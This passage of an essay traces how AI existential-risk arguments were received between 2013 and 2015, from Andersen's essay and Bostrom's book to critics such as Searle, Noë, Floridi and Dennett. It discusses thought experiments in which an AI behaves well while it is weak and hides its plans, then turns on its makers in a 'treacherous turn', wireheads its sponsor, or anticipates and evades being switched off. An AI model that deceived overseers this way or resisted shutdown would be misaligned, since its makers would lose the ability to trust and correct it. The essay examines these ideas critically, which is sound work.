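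Dewey's claim depends heavily on the words "strong" and "most". A machine that wants only a few solar panels can leave the Earth intact. Like the gorilla comparison, the claim also leaves out the fact that engineers don't choose goals at random. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter, in the thread *Is artificial intelligence more a threat to humanity than an asteroid?* (2013), added that people, unlike other animals, can communicate precisely, and that any superintelligence would know it. The reader thought humans would certainly talk to apes and whales if they could find a reliable way, and saw no reason why an AI wouldn't talk to us. That's a fair objection to the ant comparison, but a builder who could talk to ants might still want to put up the building.

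### A machine that only answers questions

Andersen thought that no rational community would hand its civilisation over to an AI, and that few would build a "genie", a machine that grants wishes by inventing new technologies. But someone might think it safe to build a machine that only answers questions. Bostrom calls this an oracle, after the priestess at Delphi.

Dewey imagined an oracle whose makers press a button to reward it for each good answer. The machine's goal would be to get button presses, and good answers are only one way of getting them. It might behave well for as long as it needed people to press the button, so its makers could infer little from this about what it would do once it had more power. Andersen and Dewey discussed ways of confining such a machine and doubted that any would be safe enough.

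The most important idea in this part of the essay is that good behaviour might be a poor guide to a machine's goals. It is also an awkward idea, because it lets a pessimist suspect every well-behaved machine. A critic could question two assumptions in Dewey's story. He began with "let's say" the machine wants button presses, but a machine trained with rewards might end up wanting something else. He also assumed that the machine never makes a mistake, but a less capable one might try to cheat too early, which would warn its makers.

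The essay has a similar problem following its own advice. Andersen told readers not to imagine a person, but then gave them a character who flatters people, waits and betrays them. Dewey even called the confined machine "your enemy", a term that doesn't fit an impersonal force like a hurricane. A defender can reply that deception is an effective plan for many goals, so a machine could deceive people without having human feelings, but most readers will still picture a con man.

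Andersen's guess about genies now looks wrong. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) classifies ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, as an oracle. It classifies the custom versions that came a year later, which users could link to actions, as genies. The word "genie" overstates what those products could do, since none of them could create new technologies from nothing. But companies were clearly not reluctant to let their question-answering machines take actions.

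### Why Bostrom hoped to find nothing on Mars

Andersen then brought up NASA's Curiosity rover, which was looking for signs of past life on Mars. Bostrom hoped it would find none. Researchers at his institute thought that a civilisation with self-copying probes could colonise the Milky Way in less than a million years. Many planets are much older than the Earth, so some civilisation should have done this by now, but astronomers see no sign of one. Robin Hanson, a research associate at the institute, concluded that a "great filter" must stop dead matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy.

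People have already been lucky if the filter is in humanity's past, but they probably won't get much further if it lies ahead. If the filter is equally likely to be the origin of life, some later step that humans have already taken, or something still to come, the chance that it lies ahead is one in three. Finding life on Mars that began independently would mean life starts easily, which would roughly rule out the first possibility and raise the chance to one in two. A fossil with a backbone would be worse news, because it would also rule out many of the later steps.

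This argument, though clever, gives little support to the AI half of the essay. An AI that destroyed its makers and wanted more resources would itself spread through the galaxy, and astronomers could see its work as easily as any civilisation's. A runaway AI is therefore a poor candidate for the great filter, unless for some reason it doesn't spread. A MetaFilter reader raised part of this objection, asking why waves of alien intelligence hadn't washed over the Earth millions of years ago if such minds are inevitable. Another replied that the galaxy is too big for anyone to have stumbled across us, but a civilisation that takes a million years to fill the galaxy has had time to do it thousands of times.

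### The critics were on MetaFilter

All six researchers Andersen interviewed for *Omens* worked at FHI or had a formal connection to it. He quoted no one who thought the danger was far-fetched, and no AI researcher from outside the institute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had founded a charity that asks people to give away 10% of their income, came closest to dissenting. He wasn't sure whether existential risk was a bigger issue than global poverty and had been splitting his efforts between them, though he found it "increasingly plausible" that existential risk was the biggest moral issue in the world.

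Andersen's style makes the lack of critics harder to notice. He often moves from a quotation to his own prose without saying where the researcher's claim ends, so a reader can't tell whether the heroin example came from a paper, a conversation or Andersen himself. This style makes the essay far more enjoyable than the Atlantic interview, and the essay also explains more about AI. But the interview clearly separates Andersen's questions from Bostrom's answers.

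MetaFilter's readers raised some of the missing objections. One called the AI part "a tired SF cliche masquerading as deep philosophical insight". Another thought that power and heat would limit AI, because the brain is so efficient that a comparable machine might use several orders of magnitude more energy. But even a machine that needed a million times the brain's 20 watts would use 20 megawatts, which is feasible for a large data centre, so the objection is stronger against cheap copies than against a single machine.

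A third reader complained that the essay jumps straight to an all-knowing oracle. People would first build general intelligences less capable than themselves, the reader argued, and would learn from them and change in the process. This is the best objection in the thread, because Dewey's story is much less frightening if many weaker systems come before his oracle. Another reader raised a danger that Andersen barely touched on, that owners could stop hiring clever people, who have "qualms", and buy as many obedient machines as they liked.

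### Which part each site passed on

Gizmodo's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*, originally an io9 post, reprinted only the first three answers from the Atlantic interview, in which Bostrom describes machine intelligence as a possible source of weapons. Jason Kottke linked to the interview on his blog in February 2013, under the same title, and wondered whether every civilisation makes some discovery that destroys it, such as a nanotech virus. A week later he found a name for this idea in Andersen's essay.

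Kottke's next post, *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, quoted the passage about the question-answering machine and called it "the most harrowing thing I've read in months". *Well written article on the future of humanity*, a LessWrong post, described *Omens* as perhaps the best introduction to existential risk for a general audience.

Gizmodo's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid*, another io9 post, quoted the warning about anthropomorphising and the comparison to a hurricane. But it also said that "for these thinkers" AI is a much more deadly threat than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war, while Dewey had said only that he wasn't sure whether AI was the biggest risk.

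Quartz's *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct* turned the essay into a list "in increasing order of existential dread", from nuclear weapons through biological weapons and AI to the silence of the universe. It also credited Bostrom with Dewey's words about the machine and its button, which gave a software engineer's thought experiment the authority of an Oxford philosopher. The mistake is easy to make because the essay is about Bostrom but Dewey explains the danger.

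Paul Gilster openly skipped the AI section in *Bostrom* (2013), a post on his space travel blog, Centauri Dreams. The post concentrated on the great filter and the colonisation of the galaxy, and concluded that humanity needs a robust space programme. Gilster hoped that colonies beyond Earth would survive any catastrophe at home, including "runaway artificial intelligence". Colonies would help with an asteroid, but they wouldn't help much against an AI that can also build spacecraft.

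The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, highlighted the essay's discussion of future generations. It quoted Andersen's sentence calling humanity "a fire hose of future lives" that extinction would choke off, and presented it as his paraphrase of Bostrom. In the essay, Andersen uses the sentence to explain the dilemma that Ord was struggling with. The foundation gave its readers the argument for putting extinction first but left out Ord, who hadn't made up his mind.

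The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the essay had been "very popular", citing Kottke and the Long Now Foundation as evidence but giving no figures. A year later, The Next Web's *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014) still called AI a "perhaps unexpected" subject for an institute on human extinction to study alongside nuclear war and meteor strikes.

*Omens* is the only Aeon piece among the institute's press entries on AI, though that list would leave out any interviews with philosophers who worked elsewhere. In 2016 Aeon published a sceptical answer, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, which the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote himself rather than giving an interview.

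## Bostrom's book and the philosophers who disagreed in public, 2014–2015

The AI chapter that kept growing in 2012 became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which Oxford University Press published in Britain in July 2014 and in America that September. The book is dense, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) treated its place on the Times best-seller list as a curiosity. Many people who never read it encountered its argument through a fable about sparrows, an example about paperclips, and Bostrom's interviews.

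### The sparrows and the owl

The fable opens the book. Some sparrows, worn out from building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them, look after the old and the young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. The flock decides to search for an owl egg. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl, but an elder replies that finding an egg is hard enough, so taming can wait. Two or three birds stay behind to work on it. They soon see the elder's point, because owl-taming is very hard to learn without an owl. Bostrom left the story unfinished and dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

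The sparrows' mistake is doing things in the wrong order, which is still a mistake when the deadline is distant. Rob Bensinger made this point in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). He wrote that it would be little comfort to learn that AGI is 200 years away if safe AGI is 250 years away.

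Bostrom's story about sparrows who want to raise an owl is a slightly misleading analogy for AI. Owls eat small birds, so readers know the sparrows are in danger before anyone has argued for it, whereas Bostrom argued that AI could be dangerous without being a predator. The sparrows also have to accept an owl as it is, while engineers can build many weaker AI systems first.

### Paperclips, pi and electrodes

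Bostrom's other famous example, described in Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), is a superintelligent agent whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. Like the machine that calculates pi, it has a reason to get rid of people, and it could also use the atoms in their bodies. Bostrom claimed, as Dewey had, that most final goals would lead to much the same outcome if the agent could fully achieve them. Chen wrote in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) that Bostrom invented the example because people picture a superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd.

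A reader called Martin Tornberg commented under the interview that no superhuman intelligence would want to maximise paperclips, since that is "not even a remotely intelligent goal". He was rejecting the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom had already defended against this objection. A reader on the MetaFilter thread *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014) made a better objection, that chess programs can beat anyone and haven't started killing people or blotting out the sun. This is true, but the paperclip example requires a machine that can plan across the whole world, which nobody had in 2014.

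Slate published Bostrom's own short version in September, under an alarming headline. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) and the blog Afflictor both reprinted a passage that is much calmer than the headline. In it, Bostrom compared an AI with a green, scaly space alien. Because it evolved, the alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and a sociable alien might resent freeloaders or worry about its reputation. An AI needn't care about any of these things.

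He also gave a reason, missing from his 2012 paper, for thinking that pointless goals are easier to build in than humane ones. A programmer can easily write code that measures how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but it would be very hard to write code that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice. So if engineers have to define the goal as a quantity the machine can measure, they will be able to build machines with pointless goals before machines with humane ones.

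The "if" matters because engineers can also train a system on examples of what people approve of without ever defining approval, and later chatbots learned partly in this way. The problem then is that the system may learn something that only correlates with approval. Being easy to write also doesn't make a goal likely. Counting digits of pi is an easy goal to write, but no company would spend a fortune on a superintelligence to do it.

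People would be more likely to ask an AI for something pleasant. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's book, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, so it gives helpful answers and makes money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it hides the idea and waits.

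Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". The machine in Daniel Dewey's story about the reward button wanted the button from the beginning, but Bostrom's machine has no secret plan at first, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong in the early tests. He imagined that in the years beforehand, smarter driverless cars would crash less and smarter military robots would cause less collateral damage, and people would conclude from sound statistics that smarter machines are safer.

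Bostrom doubted that somebody could just pull the plug, because a superintelligence would see this coming. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against humans if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck. He thought it pointless to ask whether people should stop building AI, because the incentives are strong and the work is spread over many fields and countries. He compared humanity to a school bus speeding down a mountain road, full of quarrelling children, with nobody in the driver's seat. This is bleaker than Price's image of a vehicle with a committee at the wheel. It also fits slightly awkwardly with the book of strategies Bostrom had just written, since it leaves nobody in a position to follow them.

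Russ Roberts, the host of the podcast EconTalk, questioned him harder. According to Afflictor, Roberts was very sceptical and couldn't see how a machine would escape human control and become something like God.

### Hawking, Musk and an open letter

Famous people were also issuing warnings by then. In spring 2014 Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a joint article against complacency about superintelligent machines. In August Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He later guessed that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and Bill Gates said he agreed with him. *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi 2022) quotes both men. Hawking told a television interviewer on 2 December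 that AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new group that Tegmark and Tallinn had helped to found, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial, and many AI researchers signed it. MIRI complained that most people probably learned only that Stephen Hawking finds AI scary. These statements added little to Bostrom's argument, but they gave philosophers who disagreed with it a reason to say so in public.

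### Searle: no consciousness, no motive

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued since 1980 that running a program isn't enough to give a machine a mind. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the symbols and passes back answers that would convince a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word. New Savanna (2017), a blog whose writer never quite accepted the argument, summed it up as "all syntax, no semantics". Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), published after Searle's death that September, still used it to separate AI from human thought.

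Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books in October 2014, in "What Your Computer Can't Know". He began by distinguishing things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that exist only because people treat them in a certain way, such as money. He placed consciousness in the first group and computation in the second. COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* gives his example of a machine that adds 2 and 2. Its circuit changes state and produces a 4, but the 4 means nothing until a person interprets it.

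Searle then turned to Bostrom. He argued that real beliefs and desires require consciousness, which computers lack, so computers have no motives and are only designed to behave as if they did. Fear of a malicious superintelligence is justified only if its malice is real, he argued, and without consciousness "there is no possibility of its being real". He concluded that computers rising up and killing us "all by themselves" are not a real danger, though he granted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine took this to mean that computers, like other tools, are dangerous only when people misuse them.

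Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied almost at once that Searle was wrong because the danger is in the machine's behaviour. He pointed out that a self-driving car needs no motive to run somebody over, and that Google had worked hard to make its cars safe. Hibbard was more worried about future machines that would run the world economy and keep everybody company. One of them might change the people whose approval it was supposed to earn so that they approved of whatever it did.

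Searle's argument doesn't cover Bostrom's paperclip maker, because he considered only a machine ordered to kill and a machine that decides to kill. The paperclip maker's owners order something harmless, and killing people turns out to be a good way of doing it. Bensinger gave a small real example of harm that nobody ordered and no machine intended. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million.

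Searle had partly conceded the point when he wrote that nobody cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess. A computer that can fly a plane without being conscious can also crash one. At most, his argument shows that a machine could never murder anybody, because murder requires intent, but it could still kill people. His claim about computation doesn't rule out harm either. If someone connects the adding machine to a sluice gate, it can flood a valley whether or not anyone reads the 4 as a number.

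Price and Chalmers had already given much the same answer, and so had Bostrom, in two passages of his book that Searle didn't mention. As Bensinger pointed out, the book's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it is conscious. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that, contrary to Searle, a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something), but that this seems irrelevant.

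Searle could still have reached his conclusion from a different premise, that no machine could plan or invent as well as people do without being conscious. MIRI admitted that nobody can rule this out. But Searle didn't argue for it, and his own example counts against it. He said that IBM's Deep Blue was not literally playing chess because it wasn't conscious of anything, yet the computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Doubts about machine minds also don't rule out danger from AI. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, found strong grounds for believing that computers will never match every human mental faculty, but he still thought that such limited machines might threaten humanity's existence.

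Searle's misreading is understandable, because Bostrom used words that imply intentions, such as "treacherous" and "strike", and told Oxford University Press that where there is "a superintelligent will" there is most likely a way. Searle's claim that Bostrom expected intelligent computers "soon" is harder to excuse. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers gave median estimates of a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom thought these estimates gave too little probability to later dates.

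Some readers still sided with Searle. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) called his case persuasive. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022) was still asking whether many people who work on AI risk would be wasting their time if Searle was right.

### Noë: amoebas and slaves

Alva Noë, another Berkeley philosopher, wrote two columns on the subject for NPR, the American public radio network. He denied that anyone has made an intelligent machine at all, a more basic premise than the one Searle rejected. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that a clock keeps time but doesn't know what time it is. Likewise, he argued, IBM's Watson computer answered no questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because people used it to play the game, as they use a clock to tell the time. In his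 view an amoeba does more than either, because it seeks food, makes itself, and turns its surroundings into a place where some things are good for it and others bad. Noë said he would start worrying when IBM built something with the agency and awareness of an amoeba. Gizmodo ran the column as *Amoebas Are Still More Intelligent Than Our Most Powerful Computers*.

Price had challenged sceptics to say where in evolution biology did something that no machine could do. Noë could answer that it happened with the first living cell. That line is less arbitrary than most, since a cell, unlike a clock, has needs. But it concerns whether anything matters to the machine, while Bostrom's argument concerns what the machine can do. Watson failed Noë's amoeba test and still beat the human champions at *Jeopardy!* If a machine could outdo people at everything else and still fail that test, anyone waiting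 for it to pass would get no warning of its abilities.

Noë still held this view nearly ten years later, when he wrote in his Aeon essay *Rage against the machine* that computers don't write or play and "don't even compute".

His second column, *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2015), makes a more original objection. Noë had heard Bostrom say on the radio that people must make sure superintelligent machines have our values. Noë replied that if machines can't have values, engineers are "just talking about making safe appliances". If they can, he argued, they are persons with needs of their own, and imposing our values on them is slavery.

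Bostrom could happily accept the description of his work as making appliances safe, except for the word "just", because an appliance that could invent things and foresee attempts to switch it off would be hard to make safe.

The charge of slavery is more interesting, but Noë moved too quickly from having goals to being a person. The machine that calculates pi has a goal in Bostrom's sense, but that doesn't show whether it has needs or feelings. Even if it did have them, engineers who give a machine its first values aren't overruling anybody, because nobody exists beforehand to overrule, and the machine must start with some values. Noë's charge would be much fairer against engineers who kept rewriting the values of a conscious machine that objected. Bostrom wasn't indifferent to such minds either. A reader in the MetaFilter thread quoted a passage from the book on what Bostrom called "mindcrime",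 in which an AI creates trillions of conscious simulated people, experiments on them and destroys them like laboratory rats.

Noë ended by wondering whether the weak could persuade the strong that they matter, and suggested that machines smarter than people might also be more reasonable. This is a more careful version of Tornberg's hope, and the orthogonality thesis is a reason not to rely on it. Noë also wrote that a group of thinkers and executives had signed a statement urging people to slow down. He apparently meant the Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked for research rather than a slowdown.

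### Floridi: giant turkeys and toasters

Luciano Floridi of Oxford disagreed with both Bostrom and Searle. Searle had reviewed Floridi's book *The Fourth Revolution* in the same essay and mistaken him for a believer in thinking machines. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided".

In spring 2015, Floridi sorted the whole debate into two churches in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He attributed three dogmas to the Singularitarians: that some superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent it or make it benign. The AItheists, such as Searle, believe that computers can never think, so there is nothing to talk about.

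Floridi accepted more of Bostrom's argument than his tone suggests. He agreed that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but added that they would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did. He denied that a superintelligence is at all likely. He was unimpressed that the idea involves no contradiction, since there is also no contradiction in supposing that a relative you never heard of has just died and left you $10 million. Daniel Dennett made a similar complaint that January, when he said that the singularity had the earmarks of an urban legend.

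Floridi borrowed a joke from The Economist to mock predictions based on Moore's law. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds by 2014. At that rate, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is about right, since a turkey that doubles in weight every 72 years would outweigh the Earth by then. The conclusion is absurd because growth that starts out exponential usually levels off.

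This is a good reply to anyone who treats Moore's law as a proof, but a curve can level off at any height. A turkey's body gives out long before it reaches the size of a house, but nobody knows where machine ability would level off. If it did so at a thousand times the human level, Bostrom would still be right about the danger, even though Floridi was right that the curve flattens.

Floridi's more serious reason for doubt was that scientists understand too little about the brain and intelligence to know how to begin building true AI. Bensinger had already answered a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks with the example of flight. The failures known in 1850 gave people reason to doubt that flight was near, but not to be confident that it was centuries away. Likewise, the ignorance Floridi described justified calling superintelligence unlikely in the near future, but not calling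 any concern about it "laughable".

The best reply to Floridi comes from his own essay. He wrote that digital devices outperform people at more and more tasks, including predicting what people will do, "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". If a machine can outperform people without understanding anything, then superintelligence doesn't require true AI, because Bostrom defined it by performance. Floridi gave no reason why machines shouldn't also come to outperform people at programming or long-term planning. He could answer that such devices work only where people have rearranged the world to suit them, as a dishwasher works only on dishes that somebody has loaded. That limit is real, but Floridi himself stressed that people keep rearranging more of the world in this way.

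Floridi also offered a bet. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had said in July 2013 that many AI researchers expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plateful if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, before 16 July 2018. No program did, but ChatGPT appeared a little over four years later, and conversation was no longer a safe example of what computers can't do. Floridi doesn't count that kind of success as true AI, and his 2022 paper still has "Sci-fi Distractions" in its title.

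His moral objection was that the worry was a "rich-world preoccupation" that draws attention from famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) had raised a similar doubt about climate change. Bostrom told Salon that he wrote the book to improve the chances of success when people "eventually have to make this transition", and that nobody knew exactly how hard the problem was.

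Floridi's objection about distraction depends on his view that superintelligence is wildly implausible. He is plainly right if the chance of extinction is one in a billion, but nobody would call a 5% chance a distraction from poverty, since extinction would kill the poor as well. The objection therefore can't help settle how likely the danger is, and we have to return to his arguments about turkeys and toasters for that.

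Others answered him less carefully. In January 2016, Floridi (2016) told Financial Times readers in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* that Musk feared a "Terminator-like" machine. A week later, TNW (2016) called Floridi a "Mickey Mouse" philosopher and appealed to common sense and the "unrelenting logic" of Moore's law, the same habit that the turkeys are used to mock.

Floridi wrote that the real problem is not HAL from *2001* but H.A.L., "Humanity At Large", because people may misuse their technology and harm much of the planet. Bostrom's examples fit that description better than Floridi acknowledged. People choose the paperclip machine's goal and switch it on, and the sparrows in his fable go looking for the owl egg.

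## Edge's question on thinking machines, January 2015

Searle, Noë and Floridi each chose when to answer Bostrom and at what length. In January 2015 John Brockman asked Bostrom and several other philosophers the same question at the same time: "What do you think about machines that think?" Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) contains 186 answers and about 131,500 words, an average of some 700 words per answer. At most about a dozen contributors were philosophers. Most of the others were scientists, writers, artists or people from the software business.

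The contributors seem to have written without seeing one another's answers. Bostrom, for example, could only hope that the others would follow Brockman's request to leave out science fiction. The philosophers therefore disagree without replying to one another, and readers have to find the disagreements themselves.

Brockman's introduction emphasized the dangers of AI. He wrote that AIs, if they achieve "Superintelligence" (which he credited to Bostrom), could pose "existential risks" that lead to "Our Final Hour", the title of a book by Martin Rees. He also quoted Stephen Hawking on the end of the human race. In 2012 many newspapers had illustrated such ideas with the Terminator. Brockman had just asked his contributors what kind of government an AI would choose for us, which itself sounds much like science fiction, but he then told them "it's time to grow up" and listed the films and books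 he was tired of.

Brockman had already brought up Bostrom's book in *The Myth Of AI*, an earlier Edge feature built around a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier.

The question was loose enough for the physicist Freeman Dyson to dismiss it in three sentences. He didn't believe that thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. If he was wrong, he wrote, his thoughts on the question were irrelevant, and if he was right, the whole question was irrelevant. His answer is funny, but a machine that doesn't think can still do harm, as Searle's critics had pointed out.

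### Bostrom: too many opinions, too early

Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, began with the humans who think about machines that think. He complained that they form opinions too quickly, squeeze any complex new idea into a familiar cliché, and for some "bizarre reason" want to discuss novels and films. Many senior intellectuals, he added, hadn't heard of the recent work on superintelligence. He then made five claims:

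- Machines are very bad at thinking, except in certain narrow domains.
- They will probably be better at it than people one day.
- There is little information about when, so people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates.
- Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take less time than getting from the AI of 2015 to human level.
- Superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity.

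These claims are milder than Bostrom's reputation suggests. If human-level AI takes 50 years and superintelligence another 40, he would be right that the second step is quicker, even though 40 years is too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

He gave no argument for his claim about the best or worst thing in history, saying only that he had described his reasons elsewhere. He also left out the examples of the sparrows, paperclips and electrodes. His answer was a careful summary for people who knew the book, but it didn't explain to newcomers how something terrible might happen.

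Bostrom then wrote that the chance of a good outcome depends mainly on how hard the problem is in itself, meaning what happens by default and how difficult that is to control. He added that recent work suggested the problem was harder than people might have supposed, but that somebody might find an easy solution, or things might work out with no special effort.

His request for more research still makes sense if the outcome depends mostly on how difficult the problem is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the problem is so easy that things go well regardless of research, and a 40% chance that it is so hard that they go badly regardless. In the remaining 20% of cases, suppose research raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. The overall chance of a good outcome then rises from 46% to 52%. Difficulty alone decides the outcome in 80% of cases, but a gain of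 six percentage points would still be an enormous return on some researchers' salaries.

Bostrom also wanted to recruit talented people early, so that they would be in place when the problem became clearer. He thought the field needed mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and "maybe" philosophers. Recruiting early is a good answer to the sparrows who found that they couldn't learn owl-taming without an owl, because even if early research fails, somebody will be ready when advanced AI arrives.

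Hans Halvorson, a philosopher at Princeton, wrote that computers reason within a system of rules, while people can also judge the system and switch to a better one. He suggested that switching might require free will, emotions or goals. If machines could never do it, an intelligence explosion would probably stall, because better designs sometimes need a new way of describing the problem. But Halvorson said only that nobody had yet built a machine that could do it. A program that tries two methods and keeps whichever works better already makes a simple choice of this kind.

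### Harris: suppose the machine obeys

Sam Harris, whom Edge lists as a neuroscientist and philosopher, agreed with much of Bostrom's case but thought chaos was probable even if the machine was perfectly obedient. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, he asked readers to imagine an AGI that does exactly what its makers intended. Its owners might become unimaginably rich while everyone else was left to starve, and rival governments might do something desperate if they heard that a Silicon Valley company was about to finish one.

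If he was right, solving the control problem isn't enough, and a lot depends on who owns the machine and what they do with it. Bostrom could reply that losing control is worse, since people can still correct a greedy owner or a bad government. That may be true, but it needs an argument, and he doesn't give one in his answer.

Harris also asked whose values should count, which Bostrom's phrase "human values" doesn't address. He pictured ten young men drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to flip the switch for everybody else.

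His argument about speed is less convincing. He imagined a computer no more intelligent than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but a million times faster, which would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is about right, but it covers only the time spent thinking, and a biologist who thought a million times faster would still have to wait for cells to grow.

### Dennett: machines that don't understand

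After his joke about the urban legend, Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts University, warned that people were about to hand control of their lives to artificial agents that can't think. He didn't claim that superintelligence was impossible, but he thought the alarm about it distracted people from this closer danger.

Dennett argued that each step in handing thinking over to machines makes sense when people take it. There is no reason to do large sums on paper when a calculator is faster, and a satnav keeps track of a driver's position better than the driver does. If IBM's Watson turns out to diagnose illness better than doctors, he argued, using it becomes a moral duty, and a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. He thought that law and even science done by people might become niche crafts, like artisanal pottery.

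Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people didn't fool themselves about what the machines understand and didn't let their own skills wither. He was pessimistic about self-deception, because people have credited machines with too much understanding ever since Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's primitive chat program. As for skills, he thought society had become so dependent on the internet that a crash could destroy it within days.

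He concluded that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". The Watson example doesn't quite fit this, since a machine that provably beats the doctors isn't beyond its competence. The danger must come afterwards, when people who rightly trusted a machine with one job trust it with another that nobody has tested it on.

Dennett mostly wrote about a different danger from Bostrom's, that people will hand authority to clueless machines. This danger shrinks as machines become more competent, while Bostrom's grows, so a society could suffer from clueless machines for 20 years and from very capable ones after that. Dennett contradicted Bostrom only about which danger deserves attention now. Keeping authority in human hands, as Dennett advised, would also make Bostrom's disaster harder to bring about, because in Bostrom's "treacherous turn"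 people also hand over authority one sensible step at a time, on the strength of good statistics.

Experience with language models has so far supported Dennett's worry about misplaced trust. They write so fluently that it's easy to forget they can be wrong, and in 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. A little evidence also suggests that relying on AI can weaken people's skills. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in about 22% of patients, down from 28% before the AI was introduced. This was not a controlled trial, so something else may have caused the drop.

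The word "clueless" fits today's models less well. They now write most of Anthropic's code, and though they may understand nothing, programming isn't obviously beyond their competence.

### Clark: you are what you eat

Andy Clark, a philosopher who studies how minds use bodies and tools, came closest to contradicting Bostrom, though without naming him. Bostrom had told Slate's readers that an AI might have less in common with people than a green, scaly alien would. In *You Are What You Eat*, Clark (2015) suspected that learning machines would think in more recognisably human ways as they learned more.

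His reason was what he called the "big data food chain". A machine with general intelligence needs general facts about the world, and the biggest store of them is what people leave online, which for Clark included Facebook posts and countless pictures of babies, cats and potatoes that look like the Pope. Engineers might not be able to read what the machine had learned, but because its data came from human lives, it would probably use human-like concepts and might even apply ethical labels much as people do. Clark called all this tentative and "at least a little playful".

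Clark's argument is much more convincing about concepts than about goals. A con man shares his victims' concepts and understands their feelings, and this helps him rob them. Bostrom could accept that a superintelligence would understand people perfectly and still ask why it should care about them. Clark acknowledged that motivation and emotion might depend on having a body, but replied that gut feelings have left traces in the data too. A machine can learn from those traces what fear looks like without being afraid.

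Clark was also too quick to take comfort in the idea that if machines turn on us, they will do it in familiar ways. He hoped people could avoid this by "extending due respect and freedom". Respect and freedom often keep the peace between people of roughly equal strength, but they work less well with people who have absolute power. Freedom is also what someone working on the control problem would least want to give an untested superintelligence.

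Other contributors thought machines would remain strange because they lack bodies and feelings. June Gruber and Raul Saucedo, a psychologist and a philosopher, described a hiker who meets a mountain lion, thinks "I need to stay calm" and feels afraid. They argued that a single process produces both the thought and the fear, and that computers do something that resembles only part of it. If so, Clark was wrong about the likeness, which makes Bostrom's alien more plausible. Noga Arikha, a research associate at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, also stressed the body and concluded that machines would go on evolving "according to our needs". That doesn't follow, since a machine can pursue a badly chosen goal without feelings.

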